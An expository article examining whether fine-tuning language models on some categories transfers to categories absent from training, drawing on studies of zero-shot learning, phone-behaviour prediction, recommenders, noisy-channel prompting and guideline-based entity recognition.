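# Whether fine-tuning a language model on some categories transfers to categories it was not trained on

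## What counts as an unseen category for a fine-tuned model?

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. A bank might fine-tune a model to sort customer messages by topic. Its examples will cover some topics thousands of times, others a handful of times and some not at all, but customers will write about all of them. Published findings on how often a model gives the right answer for topics missing from its examples range from "almost never" to "most of the time". Much of this variation comes from what each research team meant by "unseen" and how it counted a correct answer.

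### What fine-tuning changes

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a neural network processes an enormous body of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The leading models have more than a trillion weights and train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines.

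The quantity that training pushes down is the next-token loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, and a probability of 0.25 costs 1.39. Supervised fine-tuning keeps this loss but uses pairs of an input *x* and a correct answer *y*, and commonly counts only the tokens of the answer:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

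In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) counted every token toward the loss when they pretrained a small model on web text, but only the tokens after the equals sign when they then trained it on sums.

A category without examples adds nothing to this loss, so fine-tuning never directly trains the model to answer correctly in that category. The model's correct answers there must come from pretraining or from something that training on the other categories happened to improve.

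The form of the answer also matters. A model can write its label as text, or it can pass its internal state to a classification head, a small added layer with one output per category. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) found little difference in accuracy between the two when sorting prompts into safe and unsafe, categories that both had plenty of examples. The choice can matter much more for an unseen category, because a head starts from new weights and training gives it no examples of what belongs in that category, whereas a written label reuses the output layer from pretraining. In *Retrieval-Augmented Classification of Environmental Mitigations in Hydropower Licensing Documents* (2026), which used 135 categories, a fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, from 0 to 1) of 0.448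 on categories with more than 20 training examples, but zero on rare categories and on those with no examples. The paper attributes both zeros to the model's construction, though strictly that explains only the zero on categories with no examples.

Full fine-tuning lets every weight change. LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, freezes each original weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices beside it, so that the model computes with

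$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

where γ is a fixed scaling factor. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. With *B* only 16 columns wide and *A* only 16 rows high, the two together hold 131,072, which is 128 times fewer. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes LoRA as the standard way to fine-tune large models.

How much accuracy LoRA loses compared with full fine-tuning depends mostly on how carefully it is set up. Thinking Machines found that it matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded what the added matrices could store. Alderete and colleagues measured a gap of 2–3 percentage points at conventional learning rates (the size of each training step). The gap closed on one of their two models when they chose the rates for both methods by the same search. These results are for the trained task.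 *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) is probably more relevant to unseen categories, because it cites evidence that LoRA shifts a model's token probabilities less than full fine-tuning does and keeps the model closer to its pretrained knowledge. That ought to help with categories the model knows only from pretraining, but a smaller shift doesn't show that performance on them improves.

### Rare, left out, or absent altogether

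Most real datasets are long-tailed, meaning that a few categories supply most of the examples and many others supply very few each. *Zero-Shot Learning* (Xian, Lampert and colleagues, 2017) reports that ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled pictures in about 21,000 categories, has 3,047 pictures in its largest category and only one in many others. Examples from the tail are expensive to collect, and new categories appear after training. So people fine-tune on the examples they have, sometimes only those from frequent categories, as in one experiment with people's frequent phone behaviours.

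The word "unseen" then covers three situations that have little in common.

If six of the bank's ten thousand messages are about forged banknotes, that category is rare but not unseen. The difference between a few examples and none can be very large. When Zeng and colleagues trained their small model on 10,000 sums without the number zero, it failed on sums with zero. When 64 of the training sums included zero, the model got more than 60% of sums with zero right.

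Now suppose the bank left out every message about bereavement. The model has no fine-tuning example of this category, but its pretraining text surely held many letters about closing a dead relative's account. Nearly all published results on "unseen" categories concern this case, where the category is absent from fine-tuning but present in pretraining, because web-scale text touches on almost anything that has a name. These results measure whether fine-tuning on some categories keeps the model's older knowledge of another usable, or makes it more usable, not whether the model can cope with something wholly new.

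A category absent from both would be, for example, a product that the bank launched last week under an invented name. Clean tests on such categories are scarce because it is hard to establish that a category is absent. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often some 4,000 concepts occurred in the pretraining data of models that match images with text. For the strongest model in one of their comparisons, accuracy was 60.4% on concepts with a count of zero and 58.9% on concepts with a count between one and ten. Many of the concepts with a count of zero probably did occur in the data. The team warns that its counts miss occurrences, and it leaves these concepts out of its main analysis.

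The experiment that left zero out of arithmetic comes closer to testing a truly unseen category. Zeng and colleagues converted most numbers in their web text to words, then discarded any document that still contained digits or mathematical symbols, which left 45% of the documents. They pretrained a model with 124 million weights on the rest, then trained it on single-digit addition and subtraction in which zero was never a term or the whole answer. It did not generalise to zero at any point in training. Two public models with a billion weights each did no better, although their pretraining had included plenty of arithmetic and only the symbols were new to them. The exclusion was not complete, because number words and common dates and times stayed in the web text, and the digit 0 still appeared in answers such as 10. Zero is also an unusually hard case. When the team withheld other digits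 in turn, the model did much better on those in the middle of the range. The experiment therefore shows that small models can fail on a category absent from both pretraining and fine-tuning, but it does not show that they would fail on every such category, still less that models thousands of times larger would.

### From the zebra to two kinds of accuracy

Researchers studied this problem, now called zero-shot learning, well before large language models existed. Zero-shot means without any labelled example of the category, in training or in the prompt. In the standard example, a system can recognise horses but has never been given a picture of a zebra. If it has learned what stripes look like and is told that a zebra looks like a striped horse, it can recognise a zebra. Two papers at the same 2008 conference proposed versions of this, one for text ("dataless classification") and one that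 came to be regarded as the first in computer vision ("zero-data learning"). The name "zero-shot learning" dates from a 2009 paper by Palatucci, Hinton, Pomerleau and Mitchell, who matched brain scans to words that had no scans in the training data.

Xian and colleagues checked the standard tests for image classifiers and found that in one of them, the underlying image network had already trained on 7 of the 12 "unseen" categories, including zebra. In a second test, 6 of the 10 unseen categories overlapped in this way, and one method's accuracy dropped from 78.6% to 59.9% on a new split without the overlap. The new split tests different animals, so some of the drop may be because they are harder to classify.

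Accuracy on unseen categories also depends on whether the trained categories are allowed as answers. In *Zero-Shot Learning Through Cross-Modal Transfer*, Socher, Ganjoo and colleagues (2013) took a set of small pictures in ten categories and withheld the training pictures for two, such as cat and truck. They trained a system to map pictures to word vectors, lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning close together, so that a cat picture would land near "dog" and a truck picture near "car". When the system only had to tell the two withheld categories apart, it was right more than 80% of the time. It did hardly better than chance when the two were cat and dog, because nothing in the other eight resembled either. When all ten categories were allowed as answers, accuracy on the withheld ones fell to between 15% and 30%, where chance is 10%. The system scored this low even with a detector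 for unfamiliar pictures, which the team had added because classifiers tend to assign test images to categories that had training examples.

These two measurements can give very different results, as a hypothetical example with the bank shows. The bank fine-tunes a model on three topics and leaves out two. A customer writes: "My mother died last month. How do I close her account?" The model gives each possible label a logit, the raw score before conversion to a probability, and chooses the label with the highest logit.

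| Label | In the fine-tuning data? | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Login trouble | yes | 4.0 |
| Disputed charge | yes | 3.1 |
| Lost card | yes | 2.2 |
| Bereavement | no | 3.6 |
| Power of attorney | no | 0.8 |

If all five labels are allowed, the model answers "login trouble", which is wrong, but if only the two unseen labels are allowed, it answers "bereavement", which is right. Suppose the bank tests the model on 100 messages about the two unseen topics. The correct label ranks above the other unseen label in 90 of them, but it also ranks above all three seen labels in only 8. The model's *unseen-only accuracy*, which allows only unseen categories as answers, is then 90%, and its *all-candidates accuracy*, which allows every category, is 8%. All-candidates accuracy can never be higher than unseen-only accuracy on the same messages, because a label that ranks above all the others also ranks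 above the other unseen ones.

The gap between the two measures can be even wider in practice. In *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition*, Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues (2016) report an image classifier with 73.4% unseen-only accuracy and 0.4% all-candidates accuracy on the same ten unseen animals. They argue for the stricter measure because seen categories are usually the common ones, so nobody can assume they will be absent at test time. The bank is in the same position. Unseen-only accuracy is still informative, because a high value means that the model can tell the unseen categories apart, even if a bias toward the seen ones hides this when all categories are candidates.

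With language models, it is harder to tell whether a paper ran an unseen-only or an all-candidates test, because the list of permitted answers may be in the prompt or in the scoring code. For example, *Brain-language fusion enables interactive neural readout and in-silico experimentation* (2025) describes a model that answers questions from recordings of brain activity. The model was retrained without any zebra trials and then had to choose between "zebra", "airplane" and "surfer". The test is not unseen-only, because the retrained model had trained on airplanes and surfers. It is not an all-candidates test either, because a photograph might show far more than three things.

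### The untuned model as the baseline

Suppose a fine-tuned model scores 63% on categories that its training left out. That sounds like transfer, and it may be the reverse. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, worked with CLIP, a model that matches images with text and can classify pictures without further training. They compared it with CoOp, a method that leaves CLIP's weights alone and learns a few vectors to stand in for prompt words such as "a photo of a", here from 16 pictures per category. Averaged over 11 datasets and with seen and unseen categories tested separately, the results were:

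| | Seen categories | Unseen categories |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | 69.3% | 74.2% |
| CLIP with CoOp | 82.7% | 63.2% |

Tuning raised accuracy by 13 points on categories with training examples and lowered it by 11 on categories without them. Without the CLIP baseline in the top row, the 63.2% on unseen categories would look like a success. The comparison slightly favors the baseline, because CLIP's hand-written prompts were intensively tuned with all the test categories in view. The size of the loss may not carry over to fine-tuned language models, since this was an image-text model with a few trained prompt vectors, but tests of those models still need a baseline like the one in the top row.

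The baseline also has to be the same model before tuning. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, fine-tuned a language model on many tasks phrased as instructions and tested it on types of task they had left out. The tuned model beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, but GPT-3 was a different model with different pretraining. It beat its own untuned version on only three of seven tasks that mostly amounted to finishing a sentence or paragraph.

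A gain over the untuned model may mean that fine-tuning improved the model's ability to handle the unseen categories, or only that it taught the model to answer in the expected form. Wei and colleagues had to give their untuned model different prompts because it could not use plain instructions. Scoring both models on the same fixed list of labels removes part of this ambiguity. Comparing the remaining gain with that of a third model, fine-tuned on the full data with all categories in their natural proportions, shows how much the missing examples would have helped.

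## Can a model tuned only on frequent categories predict the rare ones?

Meng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning Language Models for Robust Prediction of Diverse User Behaviors*, fine-tuned a language model to predict what a phone user would do next. The model predicted rare behaviours better after training on no examples of them than after training on data that included them in their natural proportions. The team also evaluated the untuned model, so the study has both comparisons needed to test for transfer.

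### The phone-behaviour experiment

The data came from the phone maker Honor, whose logs covered more than 50 million events from 24,133 users in March and April 2024. Meng and colleagues chose 37 daily behaviours, such as gaming, online shopping and checking the weather, and drew 200,000 examples at random. Each example gives a user's last 20 events, with the time and place of each, and asks for the next behaviour. Sixteen behaviours each account for more than 1% of the data, and together for over 97%. The other 21 share what is left. (The list of behaviours in the paper's first version has only 35 entries, and their shares already add up to 100%, so the true number of rare behaviours may be slightly lower.)

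The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, using LoRA. The prompt contains the history, a list of candidate behaviours, and the day, hour and place of the next behaviour. The model answers by writing the name of one candidate, so it can use whatever it learned in pretraining about cycling or taxis.

For the test that matters here, the team took 500 examples of each behaviour. A model that always answered with the most common behaviour would be right 43.6% of the time in ordinary use but only 2.7% of the time on this balanced test. The results on rare behaviours were:

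| Model | Accuracy on rare behaviours |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on all behaviours | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o, untuned | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on frequent behaviours only | 0.39 |

Based on the published shares, the full-data model had somewhat under 5,000 training examples of rare behaviours, but it scored ten points below the model that had none. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap, since there were about 10,500 test examples of rare behaviours. The description of the method implies that the test prompts listed all 37 behaviours. If so, the models had to choose among all of them, which makes the 0.39 accuracy more impressive.

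### Why frequent-only training should have failed

Fine-tuning teaches a model how common each answer is, as well as which histories tend to come before it. For a rare behaviour *r*, a common behaviour *c* and a history *x*, Bayes' rule separates the two:

$$\log\frac{p(r\mid x)}{p(c\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(x\mid r)}{p(x\mid c)} + \log\frac{p(r)}{p(c)}$$

The first term on the right is the evidence from the history and the stated time and place, and the second is the difference in frequency. In the Honor data, the most common behaviour makes up 43.6% of events and the rarest 0.0163%, a ratio of nearly 2,700, or about 7.9 nats of log-odds (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm). A model that had learned these frequencies should choose the rarest behaviour over the most common one only if the history is at least 2,700 times as likely to precede the rarest behaviour as the most common one.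 This pair is extreme; the average frequent behaviour is about 42 times as common as the average rare one, a difference of 3.7 nats.

In ordinary use, this bias against rare answers is correct. On a test where every behaviour is equally common, it lowers accuracy on the behaviours that are usually rare, and that alone might explain why full-data fine-tuning reached only 0.29. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (2023) reports that fine-tuning on factual questions helped a small model a lot when answers were about as common in the test as in training, but harmed it when the frequencies differed widely. In product recommendation, *Process-Supervised LLM Recommenders via Flow-guided Tuning* (2025) attributes models' bias toward frequent items to the standard training loss. A survey, *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*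 (2026), cites several studies in which fine-tuning strengthened the preference for popular items.

Meng and colleagues also blame the imbalance, and they describe frequent-only training as a way of eliminating it. But leaving out the rare behaviours increases the imbalance between them and the frequent ones. It lowers the frequency of the rarest from 0.0163% to zero, which makes the last term of the equation minus infinity. A model that fitted this training data perfectly would never predict a rare behaviour. An imbalance of up to about 44 to 1 also remains among the frequent behaviours.

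The individual training steps suggest the same thing. Each example raises the logit of the correct label and lowers the logit of every other label, in proportion to the probability that the model currently gives it. Frequent-only training therefore always lowers the logits of rare labels. Full-data training usually lowers them too, but occasionally raises one when that label is correct. The decrease gets smaller as a label's probability falls, so it is not very surprising that a model still gives some rare answers after frequent-only training. It is more surprising that it gave more correct ones than the full-data model.

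### What could account for the gap

The team's other explanation is that frequent behaviours teach the model how people's days are structured, and the model applies this to rare behaviours with related meanings. As evidence, Meng and colleagues plot the untuned model's internal representations of the labels, in which watching sports matches lies close to watching videos. This is weak evidence because the plot reduces 4,096 dimensions to two. Something like this probably explains much of the rise from 0.20 to 0.39. It doesn't explain the gap between 0.29 and 0.39, because the full-data model was also trained on frequent behaviours and should have learned the same things from them.

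The candidate list might explain that gap. If the full-data prompts always listed all 37 behaviours, the rarest label appeared in every example but was correct in only about one in 6,000, so the model could have learned to skip it. If the frequent-only prompts listed just the 16 frequent behaviours, the model could not have learned to skip the rare ones. It would have learned to pick the best fit from a list, and the list would only have been longer at test time. Meng and colleagues define the list as all the behaviours that the model can predict, but they do not specify which ones it contained during frequent-only training. Repeating that training with all 37 labels in every prompt would settle the question. If accuracy stayed near 0.39, the finding would be much stronger but harder to explain.

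Rare behaviours were also "unseen" only as answers, and could still appear among the 20 events in the history. If 3% of events were rare and events were independent, nearly half of all histories would contain at least one rare behaviour (the real share is probably lower, since a person's rare events tend to cluster). A model can learn from frequent behaviours that people often repeat what they did before, and then answer "taxi" because the history contains a taxi ride. The stated hour and place also help. These clues make 0.39 easier to believe, but the full-data model had them too.

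The rare examples themselves may have done some harm. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, fine-tuned two models with 7 billion weights each on facts that the models had learned well or barely learned in pretraining. Training on the better-learned facts alone matched or beat training on the full dataset, while training on the less well-learned ones lowered accuracy by 5–10%. They also prove that, in a theoretical model, training on less well-learned facts can make the model ignore the name in the question and give a generic plausible answer. If rare phone behaviours are hard to predict from a history, training on them could similarly make a model rely less on the history, and the harm would come from their difficulty rather than their rarity. The parallel is loose, because Llama's pretraining certainly covered cycling and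 the rare examples were under 3% of the data.

Checkpoint selection might also have contributed. The team trained for up to eight passes over the data and kept the version that did best on validation data. If the validation data for the frequent-only model included rare behaviours, then the model was selected partly for how well it predicted them, even though it was not trained on them.

The most useful missing comparison is a model fine-tuned from the start on all 37 behaviours, with each weighted equally. If it scored well above 0.39, then leaving out the rare examples would be a crude way to avoid the imbalance, and those examples would be worth including. Logit calibration, which adds a constant to the scores of disfavoured labels after training, could test the full-data model without retraining it. A large improvement would mean that the model could already recognise rare behaviours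 but scored their labels too low.

### What a second stage of training adds

Meng and colleagues based a two-stage method, BehaviorLM, on this finding. The first stage trains on frequent behaviours, mixed with general conversations between people and ChatGPT equal to 5% of the behaviour data. The second stage trains on 20 examples of every behaviour, including the rare ones left out of the first stage.

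In the revised version of April 2026, the second stage selects examples that the first-stage model finds difficult and that differ from one another. It then uses direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model to prefer one answer to another, here the correct behaviour over the model's own wrong prediction. The difficulty score for an example is

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{2}d$$

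where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct behaviour. The team wants to favour cases where the model confused two frequent behaviours or two rare ones, since these are harder to tell apart. But it sets *d* to 0 for exactly those cases and to 1 for everything else, including correct predictions. As printed, the formula therefore favours the wrong examples, which anyone reimplementing the method should check against the code. (The paper links to an anonymous repository.)

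BehaviorLM's accuracy on rare behaviours was 0.391 in the first version of the paper and 0.398 in the revised one. Training only on frequent behaviours gave 0.39, so the second stage improved accuracy on rare behaviours very little, even though it was the only stage with examples of them.

The second stage contributed more when the first stage used all the data. In an ablation (a test that removes or replaces one part of a method), replacing the frequent-only first stage with full-data fine-tuning lowered accuracy by a relative 10.9%, which works out to about 0.35, compared with 0.29 for full-data fine-tuning alone. This is the study's closest substitute for the missing rebalanced comparison, and it suggests that leaving the rare behaviours out at first works better. The evidence is inconclusive because the second stage uses 20 examples of each behaviour, or 740 in total, which may be too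 few to undo a bias learned from roughly 160,000.

The other ablations raise a question about the 0.39 itself. By the same conversion, accuracy on rare behaviours was:

- 0.391 with ordinary supervised fine-tuning in the second stage
- 0.380 without the conversation data
- 0.379 without the step that keeps the selected examples diverse
- 0.376 with examples selected at random

The last three variants all start with frequent behaviours and then add examples of rare ones, and all end up below 0.39. I think a somewhat different run or set-up behind the 0.39 is a more likely explanation than practice on rare behaviours making the model worse at them. Differences of a point or two in this study also probably don't mean much, because the published figures are averages over five runs, without any measure of how much the runs differed.

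The experiments with conversation data have the same problem. Accuracy on rare behaviours was 0.376 without conversations, 0.398 when they amounted to 5% of the behaviour data, and 0.348 at 20%. Replacing the conversations with mathematics problems gave 0.422, and medical questions gave 0.427. Meng and colleagues see no significant difference between the three kinds of text and conclude that the extra data works by preventing overfitting, whatever its subject. They may well be right, but if a difference of nearly three points is insignificant, the gain of about two points from adding conversations is no better established.

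The team also reversed the order, starting with the rare behaviours and those of medium frequency (between 1% and 5% of the data), which it included because the rare ones had so few examples. Accuracy fell on both frequent and rare behaviours. This fits the idea that a model should learn common patterns first. A simpler possible explanation is that the reversed first stage had less data, as the team doesn't say whether it equalised the amounts.

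Larger models did better overall, and the team found similar relative gains on frequent and rare behaviours across models with 1.5, 8 and 70 billion parameters. In the first version, however, the 70-billion model scored 0.385 on rare behaviours and the 8-billion model 0.391, so all of the gain there came between 1.5 and 8 billion. Pretraining also matters. SASRec, a standard recommendation model without language pretraining, reached only 0.094 on rare behaviours, less than half the accuracy of untuned Llama.

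Meng and colleagues advertise gains of 30.8% and 22.5% on rare behaviours. These are relative gains over GPT-4o, a 2024 model without any fine-tuning on the task, and they amount to 12.4 and 7.3 percentage points. The revised version adds a third dataset, of places that people visited in New York:

| Dataset | Untuned Llama | GPT-4o | Best full-data method based on a language model | BehaviorLM |
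|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honor phones | 0.204 | 0.325 | 0.296 | 0.398 |
| App usage | 0.300 | 0.403 | 0.373 | 0.527 |
| New York visits | 0.114 | 0.141 | 0.108 | 0.216 |

*Accuracy on rare categories.*

On the New York data, even the best full-data method scored slightly below the untuned model, as one would expect if fine-tuning on imbalanced data suppresses rare answers. BehaviorLM did best on all three datasets, but its second stage includes examples of the rare categories in each, so its results in this table are not evidence about unseen categories. The explicit figure for training only on frequent categories comes only from the Honor data.

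### Tests on emotions and products

No independent team appears to have repeated the frequent-only experiment. *LLMs Reading the Rhythms of Daily Life* (Meng, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author, proposes a different three-stage method and still describes rare behaviours as a key challenge for the field.

In the closest parallel from text analysis, *Beyond Sentiment Classification*, Fabozzi, Kim and Goetzmann (2026) fine-tuned two Mistral models, with 7 and 24 billion weights, to rate how strongly a phrase expresses each of eight emotions on a scale from 0 to 100. They left one emotion at a time out of training and tested the model on it. They also removed that emotion from the validation data, a precaution that Meng and colleagues don't report. Ratings mostly transferred to the missing emotion, though less reliably in the smaller model. This supports the idea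 that training on some categories teaches a skill that works on others. It does little to explain the puzzle in the phone data, because the model rates each named emotion separately, so "anger" can't displace "disgust" as the answer in the way that "video" can displace "taxi".

Products are a harder test because a shop has too many to list in a prompt. *HORIZON* (2026), a benchmark for predicting what users will choose next, includes a fine-tuned version of the same Llama model. After fine-tuning on a huge catalogue full of rarely chosen items, the model did no better than a search method that generated ten queries per user without any training on the task. The fine-tuning data included rare items, so this is not a direct counterexample, but it suggests that the gains on a few dozen phone behaviours may not carry over to thousands of categories.

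Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Starts in Generative Recommendation*, come closer to a direct test. They trained eight recommenders built on pretrained language models on the first 90% of purchases or views, then tested them on items that first appeared later. The unseen items had to compete with the full catalogue, so this is an all-candidates test. The systems differed in how they named an item: by an arbitrary number, by its title, or by a short learned code that reflects its description. The table gives one system of each kind, with the share of tests in which the right item was among the ten recommended:

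| Item label | Toys: seen / unseen | Short videos: seen / unseen | Games: seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary number | 5.2% / 0% | 5.1% / 0% | 4.1% / 0% |
| Title | 4.2% / 3.1% | 4.7% / 1.2% | 4.8% / 2.1% |
| Learned code | 7.1% / 0.3% | 8.2% / 0.4% | 8.0% / 0.4% |

These small percentages are still above chance, since ten random guesses among nearly 12,000 toys would include the right one less than 0.1% of the time. With titles as labels, a model can therefore find items that never appeared in its fine-tuning data, even when all the seen items are also candidates. The loss relative to seen items ranged from a quarter for toys to about three quarters for videos, though the toy result rests on only 133 unseen items. New items have no earlier purchases to train on, so this design can't show whether leaving out available examples would ever be better than using them.

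Zhang and colleagues found that larger models helped only a little, and that a further stage of reinforcement learning slightly lowered accuracy on unseen items. Systems with learned codes seem to fail mostly when producing the answer. *GenRecEdit* (2026) reports that such a model often gets the first part of an unseen item's code right, which roughly identifies the kind of product, but hardly ever recommends any unseen item. *Unifying Generative and Dense Retrieval for Sequential Recommendation* (2024) traced the same failure to probabilities that overfit the items in the training data. The phone model's task was easier because it could copy the name of a rare behaviour straight from the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the labels within a single system, titles again did far better than numbers or codes on unseen items, but clearly worse than codes on seen ones.

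## Does it help to describe the categories in words?

Recommenders that identified products by title could find new products, but one that used arbitrary numbers could not. Titles help because the model learned what the words in them mean during pretraining, so a full definition should help more. The bank could include a sentence describing each topic in the prompt, even for topics without training examples. Whether the model can use these descriptions depends first on how it produces an answer.

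### Three ways to output a category

Take the bank's model again, fine-tuned on login trouble, disputed charges and lost cards, and the message from the customer whose mother has died.

With a classification head, the model turns the message into a list of numbers *h*. The head holds another list *w* for each trained category, and multiplies the two to get the category's logit:

$$z_c = w_c \cdot h$$

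This head has three lists, so it can only classify the message as login trouble, a disputed charge or a lost card. Adding a fourth list named "bereavement" would not help without training examples, because the head never processes the name.

A model that generates the name of the category can write "bereavement", an ordinary word it learned in pretraining. But as with the phone behaviours, every fine-tuning example trained the model to favour one of the trained names over all other answers.

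The noisy-channel method, an old idea from communication theory and machine translation, reverses the direction. The model receives a label first and computes how probable the customer's message would be as the text that follows. It repeats this for each label and picks the one that makes the message most probable:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c \; p(x \mid c)\,p(c)$$

If *p(c)* is set to the same value for every label, the prediction depends only on *p(x | c)*. In the Bayes equation for the phone data, this keeps the evidence from the input and drops the difference in frequency. Training also no longer raises one label's probability by directly lowering the others'. When a message about a lost card becomes more probable after the label "lost card", other messages become less probable after that label. This has no direct effect on the probabilities of messages after "bereavement", though they may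 still change because all labels share the model's weights. The model has to process the message once per label, which is quick for five topics but slow for thousands.

Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, compared this method with "direct" models, which predict the label from the input. They used GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, and 16 training examples. In one experiment, they left a randomly chosen category out of training. They tried several kinds of fine-tuning for the direct models, including training every weight, but for the channel model they trained only a few vectors placed before the text.

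| Task | Best untuned method | Direct, all weights trained | Channel, prompt vectors trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 categories | 80.3% | 50.2% | 85.5% |
| Subjective or objective, 2 categories | 57.8% | 50.0% | 66.6% |
| Film reviews, 5 categories | 33.3% | 40.1% | 37.5% |
| Types of question, 6 categories | 38.7% | 50.8% | 34.3% |

*Accuracy on all test examples, with one category left out of training.*

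Min and colleagues report that no direct model could predict the missing category. This was inevitable on the two-way tasks, because removing one category left all 16 examples with the same answer, and the models learned to give it every time. The channel model also trained on a single category in those tasks, but it still beat the best untuned method by five to nine points. On the tasks with five and six categories, the direct model scored higher overall than the channel model, even though it never chose the missing category, because most of the test examples belonged to categories it had trained on.

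The phone-behaviour model from the previous section was also a direct model, but it named behaviours that its training had left out. Its prompt listed the candidates, unlike the GPT-2 prompts. It was also much larger and had learned to choose among 16 behaviours instead of repeating one or a few answers. So the failure that Min and colleagues found is probably limited to small models with few examples and no list of options, rather than common to all models that generate labels. Their channel model also lost its advantage with the full training data, where every category had plenty of examples and direct models did better.

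A head can do much better still when every category has examples. Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues (2025), in *Code Like Humans*, fine-tuned a Llama model with a billion weights to assign 50 medical codes to hospital notes. They report micro F1, which pools all the answers and so is dominated by frequent codes, and macro F1, which gives each code equal weight. When the model wrote out the codes, it reached a micro F1 of 0.40 and a macro F1 of 0.24. With a head that had a learned representation of each code instead of text output, the same model reached 0.71 and 0.65. The team also tuned the head's cut-off score on validation data, which may account for part of the difference. The gap is far larger than the one Alderete and colleagues found for safe and unsafe prompts, perhaps because a note can carry many codes and a model that writes them out must also stop at the right point. The design that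 works best for the bank's trained topics may therefore be unable to name a new one.

### Teaching a model to follow definitions

A category's name often doesn't fully define it. One well-known collection of labelled news text counts pronouns as mentions of a person and another does not, so a model given only the word "person" can't label both correctly. People who label such texts work from written guidelines, which define each category and list its exceptions. *GoLLIE* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a language model to use the same guidelines. The main task was named entity recognition, which means finding phrases that name a person, a disease, a song and so on. The model is now old, but the study is still one of the most informative on this question because it separated seen from unseen categories and removed the parts of its method one at a time.

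GoLLIE's prompt is a piece of Python code. Each category is a class, its definition is the text under the class name, and a comment lists a few typical phrases. In that format, a category for the bank might look like this:

```python
class Bereavement(Entity):
    """Words that report the death of a customer or a relative.
    Do not include figures of speech such as "dead tired"."""
    span: str  # such as: "passed away", "my late husband"
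```

text = "My mother died last month. How do I close her account?"
result = [
```

The model, Code Llama, completes the list, here with `Bereavement(span="died")]`. Code works well here because Code Llama was pretrained on a lot of it and because a program can parse the answer unambiguously.

A model trained this way could still ignore the definitions and memorise how each dataset is labelled. Sainz and colleagues tried to prevent this by varying the prompts during training. They shuffled the order of the categories, rephrased their definitions, and drew five typical phrases for each category from a pool of ten. They deleted some categories at random from both the prompt and the answer, so that the model would learn to use only the categories listed in the prompt. They also sometimes replaced a name such as "Person" with "LABEL_1", so that the model had only the definition to rely on.

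GoLLIE was trained mostly on data from news and medicine, then tested on new datasets from other fields such as music, politics, manufacturing and restaurant queries. The comparison model was trained the same way but without guidelines. On the datasets used in training, the two were practically equal, with an average F1 of 0.730 for GoLLIE and 0.733 for the comparison model. A definition adds nothing when thousands of examples already show how to apply a label. On the new datasets, GoLLIE scored 0.553 and the comparison model 0.423.

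Removing one component at a time showed where the gain came from:

| Version of GoLLIE (7 billion weights) | Average F1 on new datasets |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.553 |
| Without shuffling the categories | 0.559 |
| Without rephrased definitions | 0.548 |
| Without masked names | 0.546 |
| Without deleting categories | 0.540 |
| Without typical phrases | 0.499 |
| Without any of these or the definitions | 0.423 |

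Of the precautions against memorising, only deleting categories had a statistically significant effect, and it was small. Sainz and colleagues suggest that the model had little opportunity to memorise the guidelines anyway, because the loss counted only the answer tokens.

The typical phrases mattered most, but where the official guidelines had none, the team sometimes took frequent ones from the training portion of the dataset. A prompt with such phrases contains labelled examples of the category, even if only single words, so the score of 0.553 isn't strictly zero-shot. The version without typical phrases is closer to zero-shot and still beat the comparison model by 0.076, so definitions appear to account for more than half of the total gain. However, some definitions also drew on labelled data, because experts wrote the missing ones after looking at annotated development texts.

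An appendix gives separate scores for labels that occur in the training datasets and labels that don't. The team was strict about which labels counted as unseen, treating "country" as seen because the training data had "geopolitical entity".

| | Without guidelines: seen / unseen | GoLLIE 7B: seen / unseen | GoLLIE 34B: seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.412 / 0.316 | 0.546 / 0.475 | 0.547 / 0.514 |
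| Music | 0.468 / 0.622 | 0.537 / 0.749 | 0.540 / 0.763 |
| Politics | 0.459 / 0.046 | 0.640 / 0.319 | 0.644 / 0.458 |
| WikiEvents (entities) | 0.772 / 0.000 | 0.815 / 0.000 | 0.821 / 0.035 |

*F1 on datasets that were not used in training. The averages cover all the new datasets.*

On average the models did worse on unseen labels, and Sainz and colleagues conclude that guidelines and larger models both narrow the gap. But on eight of the eleven datasets that contain both kinds of label, the 7-billion-parameter model did better on the unseen ones. Nearly all of the average gap comes from WikiEvents, where the model scored zero on four unseen labels: "abstract", "body part", "information" and "side of conflict". Over the other ten datasets, the averages are 0.520 for seen labels and 0.521 for unseen ones. The model without guidelines also had almost no gap on those ten (0.360 and 0.354).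 Guidelines therefore raised both scores by about 0.16 on these datasets, and whether a label had occurred in training made little difference.

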